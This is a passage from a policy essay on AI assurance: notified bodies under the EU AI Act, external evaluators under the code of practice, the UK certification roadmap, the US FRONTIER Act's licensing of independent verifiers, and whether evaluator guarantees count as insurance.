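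| Safety-related AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and certain other products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever the law on that product requires; the AI Act mostly does not apply directly | Depends on the product; for machinery, new AI requirements must apply by August 2, 2028 |

Providers can therefore assess most of the listed uses themselves. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark without an outside assessor. It may hire one, but the assessor's report cannot replace the maker's declaration. New York City's rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires an independent bias audit.

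For biometric systems, the choice between self-assessment and a notified body depends on harmonized standards, which are European standards that give providers who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonized standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, only in October 2026. The others are still in development. If they are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. Following ISO/IEC 42001 will not exempt them, because it is not a harmonized standard under the Act.

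When the police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority does the notified body's job instead.

### What notified bodies must do

An organization applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. Accreditation helps but is not required. Under Article 29, as published by SpringLex, an applicant without an accreditation certificate can submit other documentary evidence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the organization is accredited and two months if it is not. The organization may start work only if none of them objects.

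Article 31 of the AI Act contains the main requirements:

- Independence: the body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not sell consultancy that would compromise this, and its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI.
- Competence: according to the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal, the body must have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI and data. It must also be able to judge work that it gives to outsiders.
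- Confidentiality: under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31*, staff owe professional secrecy about everything they learn, except toward the notifying authorities.
- Insurance: the body needs "appropriate" liability insurance for its assessments, unless the member state takes on the liability. The Act sets no minimum amount.

*Article 33* allows subcontracting only if the provider agrees, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the result.

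A notified body can examine the data used to train and test an AI system, demand more evidence and run its own tests. If everything else proves insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters. A provider that refuses will not get the certificate it needs to sell the system lawfully in the EU.

After designation, the notifying authority continues to monitor the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Under Article 37 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission must investigate where necessary if there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and it can suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45* sets out that notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. This makes it harder for a provider to keep trying bodies until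 it finds a lenient one. Such controls can still miss deliberate fraud, as when a notified body approved the quality system of a French breast implant maker that was secretly using industrial silicone.

In effect, notification is a license for an organization to do a narrow type of work. Anyone may test a face-recognition system and publish the results, but only a notified body can issue the certificate that lets the provider sell it. The individual assessors do not need a license and cannot be struck off a professional register. A body from outside the EU cannot be notified on its own. METR, for example, would have to set up a legal entity in a member state, unless the United States and the EU agreed to recognize each other's assessors for this purpose.

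### Getting enough notified bodies in time

The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, well before anyone needs a certificate, but designation has been slow. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it cited delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardize the Act. The number of bodies notified so far is probably small, though a reliable count is hard to find outside NANDO, the Commission's public database.

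The Omnibus is meant to speed up the process by using organizations that already assess other products. A body that certifies medical devices can make a single application covering both the device rules and the AI Act, if the device rules provide for one. It may also assess AI in those devices before it is designated under the AI Act, provided an authority has already checked its independence, integrity and staff expertise. It must apply for that designation by January 28, 2028.

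According to the Omnibus's preamble, the interim power lasts 18 months, which would end it about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. The binding text, however, sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that applied on time and is still waiting for a decision can argue that it may continue. The Commission should settle this before device makers start booking assessments.

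Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, identified by codes from a European Union list. Some codes describe the product or its use, and others describe the technology. A body that assesses scanners might apply for the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images, but those codes would not allow it to certify an emotion recognition system. One technology code covers emerging approaches, "including Agentic AI", which few assessors probably have experience with.

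The Omnibus also changes who controls some assessments. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The same applies to systems that are part of the largest online platforms. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly but apparently does not choose it. This removes one of the main objections to audits that the audited company pays for, though only for a small group of systems.

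### External evaluators under the EU code of practice

No notified body assesses general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how they can comply.

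Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. To be adequately qualified, these evaluators must:

- have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- have appropriate information security;
- agree to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it.

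METR and Apollo Research would very probably qualify for the risks they specialize in. But no authority approves them beforehand, and the developer initially decides whether they qualify. The code requires neither accreditation nor liability insurance, and it does not create a list of approved evaluators.

A developer may skip the external tests if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But a provider whose face-recognition system needs a notified body must wait until it finds one.

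| | ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Notified body | External evaluator under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it assess? | An organization's management system | A high-risk system, and usually the provider's quality system | A general-purpose model |
| Who checks its competence? | An accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation | A notifying authority | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office |
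| What does it issue? | A certificate | A certificate with legal effect | A report |
| Does the developer need it to sell in the EU? | No | Yes, where the Act requires one | No |
| Who can end its status? | The accreditation body | The notifying authority or the Commission | It has no official status to lose |

The comparison makes external evaluators look weaker than they are. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models itself and fining developers, so a developer would take a risk by choosing an obviously unqualified evaluator. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonized standards can do that, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. The light requirements also suit a field whose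 methods change every few months. An evaluator can start testing for a newly discovered danger immediately, whereas a notified body might have to wait for a standard or even a new code.

### The UK roadmap

The UK has no general AI law that requires notified bodies, so its government has concentrated on improving a voluntary market. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to do this:

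1. Certify or register individuals who show that they have the right skills.
2. Certify the processes that assurance firms use, such as a method for bias audits.
3. Accredit the firms themselves.

Registration, as the roadmap describes it, would involve more than it does in California, because a regulated industry authority would assess a person's skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard before admitting them.

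The government chose to start by certifying individuals, mainly because it considered the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying processes requires agreement on which processes are good, and a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist. It could also discourage firms from improving their methods. Certification can be slow and expensive too. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey about a cybersecurity certification scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed away because of the expense. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services vary so much that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and there were few standards to work from. Certified staff, however, could help firms win customers fairly soon.

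This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because certifying people also requires agreement on what they should know. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Certifying individuals also would not fix bad methods, since a well-qualified auditor who uses a bad metric will still produce a bad audit. The roadmap cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which suggested that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Certified auditors would also still need developers to give them information, and assurance firms listed getting it among their main difficulties.

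The government thought that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". The market was new, and it was unclear where an AI assurance profession would end and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work would begin. The necessary training did not exist. The roadmap therefore proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, followed later by certification or registration. It suggested starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

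### The consortium's first six months

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, for an initial year, to carry out this plan. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding organizations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Two independent experts are also members.

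Some of these members have an interest in the outcome. BCS had called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the government put it in charge, and might end up running the register. New certification and accreditation schemes would bring work to BSI and UKAS. Building a profession without them would be difficult, but somebody outside the group should examine whether its recommendations are worth their cost.

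By the end of its first year, according to BCS, the consortium should deliver:

- a framework of skills and competencies;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration;
- requirements on the information that assurance providers need from developers;
- recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework compatible with those of other countries;
- recommendations on how to expand the industry and turn it into a formally recognized profession.

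BCS describes a professional register as "a likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code. Even a voluntary register could become powerful if government departments or large companies hired only registered auditors.

The consortium does not appear to have finished any of these documents yet. *One year on*, the program for a September 2026 meeting held by the technology trade association techUK, described the code, the skills framework and the work on information access as "underway". In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, written for techUK and dated November 30, Buckley (2026) said the consortium was "driving work on the profession" but did not name a completed document.

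Progress on other parts of the roadmap has been mixed. The National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement, which aims to make test results from different providers comparable. The government had planned to take the first applications in spring 2026 for an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but in September techUK was still inviting members to discuss what the fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications".

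## Proposals to license AI verifiers

In September 2025 the British government considered it too early to set up a regulated body for AI assurance. Ten months later, members of the US Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require the biggest AI developers to undergo continuing assessment by a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Other large frontier developers would need only a yearly audit by an outside auditor, who would not need a license.

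### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader, 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which deals only with frontier AI, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill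 introduced in House* (2026).

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late October, the FRONTIER Act was still the main AI safety bill before Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a member of the new Congress will have to reintroduce it.

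### Two tiers of developer

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as the Illinois law does, and defines catastrophic risk in much the same way. It then sorts developers by their finances over the previous 36 months, counting their affiliates:

- A "large" frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
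- A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a tier. For example, a start-up that had spent $12 billion on training but earned only $2 billion would count as "large" rather than "very large", however dangerous its model was. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the scheme and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

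A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. Most of this provision matches the Illinois law almost word for word, including the loose test of competence and the ban on financial interests between auditor and developer.

The bill improves on Illinois in two ways. It refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches" instead of "generally accepted auditing standards", so readers are unlikely to confuse them with the accountants' standards. More importantly, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer make its audit easy by promising very little.

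Very large developers would need the same yearly audit and also have to retain an IVO. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

To pass, a developer must reduce risk to the point where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion and thinks it could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The threshold is 1 in 50, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model's risk is above or below it, because there is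 no record of past AI catastrophes to consult. Financial auditors also make difficult estimates, but when they estimate a bank's loan losses, they can consult records of past losses.

### Getting and losing a license

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An organization that wanted a license would then submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use;
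- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how its methods would keep up with changes in frontier AI;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and its subcontractors.

To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The rules could add further conditions. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on whether to grant or revoke licenses.

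The bill leaves the choice of methods largely to the applicants. This approach resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, a government sets the goal, licenses private regulators, and requires companies to buy their services. The regulators compete to find good ways of reaching the goal.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding that:

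- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

Under an exception to the rule about failed models, an IVO can keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure was due to the developer's inaction. This gives IVOs a reason to look hard for problems, but it also encourages them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness with a remedy for each. An IVO might save its license by making 200 recommendations without indicating to the developer or the government which few are important.

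An IVO may subcontract part of an assessment but remains fully responsible for it. A large accounting firm could therefore hold the license and hire METR to test the models. The subcontractor must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, so an evaluator too close to the industry to get its own license could not work as a subcontractor either.

The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, if that is later. If nobody qualifies for a license, the duty never begins. A single licensed IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. Those it had no room for would have to find another IVO within the year or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the first organization to get a license could charge almost any price.

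### Reports, opinions and warnings

An IVO would decide how often to report, but it could not leave more than six months between reports. A normal cycle would go as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report describes any failure, deficiency or "material weakness", recommends corrective action and discloses any limits on the IVO's access. The IVO's "lead assessment partner", or an equivalent official, certifies that the report is accurate, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the rules.
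2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do in response.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer an opinion, signed by the lead partner, which states its "professional judgment" on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

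The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The public version could be redacted, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic was, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full text and supporting material.

An IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days if it determines that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has developed a new capability. If it determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The IVO has no power to stop a model, but the Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

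### What the bill takes from financial audit

The term "lead assessment partner" comes from accounting firms, which are often partnerships. "Material weakness" comes from audits of listed companies' internal controls. Auditing standards also have counterparts to the signed opinion, the duty to keep supporting material for five years, and the duty to correct an earlier report.

The duty to warn the government also has a counterpart in financial auditing. Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act and sees no proper response from management must report this to the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it does not, the auditor must do so, whereas an IVO would report directly to the government without going through the board first.

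The bill leaves out most of what makes auditors members of a profession. It requires applicants to describe their staff's qualifications but does not specify any. Nobody has to pass an examination or have a set amount of experience, and there is no professional body to train assessors, write a code of ethics or discipline them. The license belongs to the organization, as notification does in the EU. If a lead partner signed a reckless opinion, the IVO could lose its license, but nothing in the licensing provisions would stop the partner from joining another IVO. An accountant who signed a reckless audit opinion could lose the right to sign audits anywhere.

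Omitting an examination is reasonable, since it would be hard to decide what to test. But the lack of discipline for individuals is a flaw, because a government can bar someone for dishonesty without testing what that person knows about AI. The Under Secretary might be able to add a rule allowing this to the licensing regulations.

IVOs also lack a common set of methods. Every auditor of a listed company in the United States works to the PCAOB's standards, but one IVO might rely on automated tests for scheming while another relies mostly on interviews and internal records. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which would help, but favorable opinions from two IVOs might still mean quite different things.

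The bill does not require the Under Secretary to inspect IVOs regularly either. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check earlier findings and could read an IVO's supporting material on request. Those powers would allow most of what the PCAOB's inspectors do.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. American law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, which gives their auditors something to check. An IVO could demand whatever records a developer had, but the bill's reporting and verification sections do not require developers to record safety decisions as they make them. An IVO asking months later why a developer released a model might have to rely on what the developer's managers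 remembered.

### State bills and the Anthropic draft

State legislators have proposed licensing AI verifiers too, in Minnesota's SF 4636 and New York's S10373. Neither is among the three state independent verification laws that WilmerHale counted. Minnesota's legislature finished its two-year term in May, and New York's bills lapse at the end of December, so supporters in both states would have to reintroduce their bills. Under state licensing, an evaluator that assessed one model for several states might need a license from each. Accountants had the same problem, and most states now let accountants licensed in another state practice without a second license.

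The FRONTIER Act might override a state license for AI verifiers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would override state laws that seek to govern frontier AI, including the Illinois audit law. Meanwhile, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it.

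Anthropic also wrote its own federal bill and circulated the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, evaluators who check developers' models would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as Stanciuc describes. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. On standards, the draft is weaker than California's registration law, which lets the state agency add professional standards later.

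| | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the assessment? | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO | A registered evaluator |
| Does the government check competence first? | No | Yes | No |
| What does the assessor judge? | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The catastrophic risk from the developer's models and practices |
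| Must the assessor report imminent risk to the government? | No | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |

An evaluator's warning would also have less effect under Anthropic's draft, because Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator were incompetent, Commerce might have to go to court with very little evidence.

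The draft does not fit well with Anthropic's earlier position. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "qualified" independent evaluators and for governments and industry to set standards for them. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep an important role in such standards. The next month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote that a federal bill should mainly be a floor that states can build on, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation and put nothing stronger in their place.

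### The argument for a license

Supporters of licensing can make the following argument:

1. Buyers and the public cannot tell good assessments from bad ones.
2. Developers choose and pay their own assessors, so they can favor lenient ones.
3. When an assessment is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the contract.
4. A license would keep out assessors who do poor work.

### Can anyone judge the quality?

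The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 that when buyers cannot judge quality, they will not pay extra for good work, so sellers of good work leave the market. He named licensing as one of the institutions that can counter this problem.

AI evaluations seem hard for outsiders to judge. Leon Staufer and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports for *Audit Cards* (2025) and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without this information, readers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Frontier developers, by contrast, are probably the most expert buyers of AI evaluations in the world and can recognize a careful evaluator, though they may not want to hire one.

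One objection to licensing is that the licensing authority may also be unable to judge quality, because methods change too fast. An examination takes years to develop, and the tests it covers might no longer work on current models by the time the first candidates sit it. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by licensing a plan instead of examining people, and by requiring revocation when methods become obsolete, but Commerce Department officials still have to notice when that happens. The expert panels could help, although many of the people who know enough to sit on them work for developers or likely applicants.

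This objection is strong against licensing people by examination but much weaker against rules of conduct, such as a ban on hidden payments.

### Does a license make assessors independent?

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, who argues that without licensing, auditors would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That prediction is plausible, but a license would only set a minimum standard, and auditors would still have an incentive to compete on leniency above it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would still choose its IVO, and nothing in the verification section stops it from choosing the most lenient one with a license.

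An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows the importance of how auditors are paid. Polluting factories there had to hire auditors approved by the environmental regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

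Changing who chose, paid and checked the Gujarat auditors largely made them honest, which official approval had not done. AI evaluations are harder to repeat than a pollution reading, so an experiment with AI assessors might show a smaller effect. Still, the result suggests that Congress should worry at least as much about how IVOs get their clients as about how they get their licenses. Licensing could help with both, because an official needs a list of acceptable assessors to assign them at random.

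The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the developer they assess. Accenture would have difficulty meeting that test because of its partnership with Anthropic, and METR might too because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies. The big accounting firms sell AI services of their own. If the Under Secretary applies the requirement strictly, almost nobody might get a license, but applying it leniently could make it meaningless.

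Even an IVO that starts out independent could come to depend on its clients for income. If six very large developers were divided equally among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients and would lose about half its income if one left.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, acknowledges the shortage. Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper calls for deep access to companies' non-public information and describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. It also says the number of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality. A demanding license would protect quality but slow that growth, at least for the first few years.

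### Protecting outsiders without misleading them

The strongest part of the argument for licensing is the claim that assessors' mistakes harm outsiders. If a careless assessor approves an AI system that sorts invoices, the customer loses money and may hire someone else next time. But the victims of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon will never have heard of the assessor who approved it. They cannot protect themselves by choosing a better assessor, and the assessor's loss of reputation afterward does not help them. Licensing therefore makes more sense for assessments of such dangers than for bias scores or management certificates.

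But a license could leave those outsiders worse off if it gave them false confidence. To license an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must find that its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation. Probably no one could honestly make that finding until the field has the settled methods that Cotra found missing. The Under Secretary would have to either refuse every applicant or sign a statement that goes beyond the evidence.

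There would be political pressure to sign, because the duty to hire an IVO applies only if one exists. Developers could then use the assessor's official status to reassure customers, as with designation in California. The bill also gives licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, so some people who relied on that reassurance might have nobody to sue.

Congress could fix much of this by weakening the required finding. The Under Secretary might have to find only that the applicant's methods were among the best available and that its reports would disclose what those methods could not detect. That finding would be true, and the government could still reject applicants whose methods were clearly inferior.

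### What licensing does elsewhere

Research on other occupations gives only limited support to the idea that licenses keep out poor work. The most encouraging evidence comes from American midwives in the early twentieth century. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing requirements reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent.

Accounting is a closer comparison, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Most American states raised the education requirement for new accountants to 150 credit hours, which usually means a fifth year of study. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (John Barrios, 2022) compares accountants who qualified before and after the change. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Barrios found no sign that those who qualified under the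 stricter rule were better.

Chiara Farronato and colleagues examined an online market for home repairs and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. In 2023, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied occupations that some American states license and others do not, and estimated that licensing reduced the total value these occupations created for workers and consumers by about 12 percent.

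Midwifery licenses could work because doctors already knew a lot about preventing infection in childbirth, and a board could check whether a midwife followed the rules. AI evaluation has much less settled knowledge of that kind, so the extra year of study required of accountants is probably a better guide to what a demanding entrance examination would achieve.

Licensing may benefit existing firms even if it does not improve quality. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a profession allowed to set its own minimum standards is likely to set them too high, because its members benefit from fewer competitors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set the standards, which reduces this danger. But the first IVOs would know more about assessments than the officials supervising them, who would naturally ask for their advice when revising the rules. A long application would also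 be easier for an established firm than for a new laboratory with a better test.

The usual drawbacks of licensing would matter less here than for electricians or hairdressers, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an expensive assessor. The license would also cover only the assessments that the bill requires, so anyone could still test a model and publish the results, including problems that an IVO had missed. Licensing only the organizations that do these assessments is therefore much easier to defend than licensing everyone who evaluates AI. It would be easier still to defend if a public body chose the IVO and collected the fee.

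Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs had licenses, how independent they were of the industry, whether they could meet demand and what kept other organizations out. Congress could use these reports to check whether the critics are right about competition. If only one or two organizations had licenses after several years, Congress would have good reason to loosen the entry requirements or hire government assessors instead.

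## AI assurance and insurance

Congress has not decided whether AI verifiers need a license, but an evaluator that promises to pay when a model fails may already need an insurance license, because it is probably selling insurance. Insurance is a promise, made in return for a premium, to pay if an uncertain event harms the insured. In most countries, only authorized insurers may sell it, and a regulator checks that they keep enough money to pay claims.

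An evaluation report does not transfer risk. If an evaluator finds that an AI agent makes few mistakes and the agent then makes an expensive one, the company using the agent bears the loss unless someone else is legally liable.

### How New York and the UK define insurance

New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Definitions; doing an insurance business*) defines an insurance contract as one that obliges a party to confer a "benefit of pecuniary value" on another if a "fortuitous event" happens. The event must harm a material interest of the party receiving the benefit. It must also be substantially beyond both parties' control, or be assumed by them to be so.

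The statute has a narrower rule for warranties and guarantees, which count as insurance only if the provider makes them "as a vocation" and not as a minor part of some other legitimate business. A promise given for free can still count as insurance, and the statute also covers any equivalent business designed to evade it.

The UK relies on court decisions, chiefly a 1904 tax case, *Prudential v. Commissioners of Inland Revenue*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, summarizes the test in *PERG 6 Guidance on the Identification of Contracts of Insurance*. A contract is insurance if the provider undertakes:

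1. in return for one or more payments;
2. to pay money or provide a corresponding benefit;
3. in response to a defined event that is uncertain and adverse to the recipient.

The benefit need not be cash. HM Revenue & Customs' *Chapter IPT03720* (2016) quotes the judge's examples of rebuilding a house and repairing a ship.

The FCA decides whether a contract is insurance by looking at the provider's obligations, whatever the contract calls them. One insurance obligation makes the whole contract insurance, even if it is a small part of the contract. The FCA is also more likely to treat a contract as insurance if its price is based on the likelihood or severity of the event it covers. But a provider with absolute discretion over whether to pay is not an insurer.

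### Where the line falls

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to approve refunds. An evaluator charges $100,000 to test it and finds that it approves 4 improper refunds in every 1,000 requests. The evaluator, the agent's developer or an insurer might then make one of these promises:

| Promise to the retailer | Is it insurance in New York? | Is it insurance in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator delivers its report and caps its liability at $100,000 | No | No |
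| The evaluator will refund its fee if it did the tests negligently | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| The developer warrants that its agent is 99 percent accurate and will repair it if it is not | Almost certainly not | Very probably not |
| The evaluator will pay the retailer's losses if the agent fails | Very probably | Almost certainly |
| The evaluator makes the same promise and buys insurance to cover the cost | Very probably | Almost certainly |
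| A licensed insurer promises the retailer directly that it will pay | Yes, lawfully | Yes, lawfully |

The liability cap is the easiest case because it limits what the evaluator might owe for its own mistakes without adding a promise to pay for anything else.

A refund for negligent testing depends on the quality of the evaluator's own work, which the evaluator controls. A promise to give a refund whenever the agent failed, however good the tests had been, would also cover failures outside the evaluator's control. The FCA considered a similar scheme, in which accountants charged a yearly fee to handle any official investigation into the tax returns they prepared. The FCA concluded that this was insurance, although some accountants argued that it was only a warranty on their own work, because the tax authority also picks returns at random and the scheme therefore covered investigations unrelated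 to that work.

The developer's warranty concerns its own product. In *Ollendorff Watch Co. v. Pink* (Crane, 1938), New York's highest court ruled against a company that promised to replace any of its watches stolen within a year. The court explained that a warranty relates to the nature or efficiency of the product, and theft has nothing to do with how well a watch works.

A developer's promise can still count as insurance. In the FCA's example, a shop that sells a freezer may promise to repair it, but a promise to compensate the customer for losses if the freezer fails is insurance. By analogy, a developer that promises to pay for every fraudulent refund is more likely to be treated as an insurer than one that promises to fix the agent. The FCA does accept obligations that are usual in commercial contracts of the same kind, so the classification may depend on what other software companies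 offer.

The evaluator's promise to pay the retailer's losses counts as insurance because the evaluator neither built nor sold the agent. The FCA usually treats a warranty from a third party as conclusive evidence that risk has been transferred. In New York, the evaluator could argue that the promise was merely incidental to its testing business. That argument might work for a single promise, but not if the evaluator put the promise in every contract and charged more for a higher limit. New York already treats a company that guarantees its searches of property records as a title insurer, but not a company that only reports what it found. The precedent is imperfect because New York law names title insurance specifically, but an evaluator who guarantees a report is doing something very similar.

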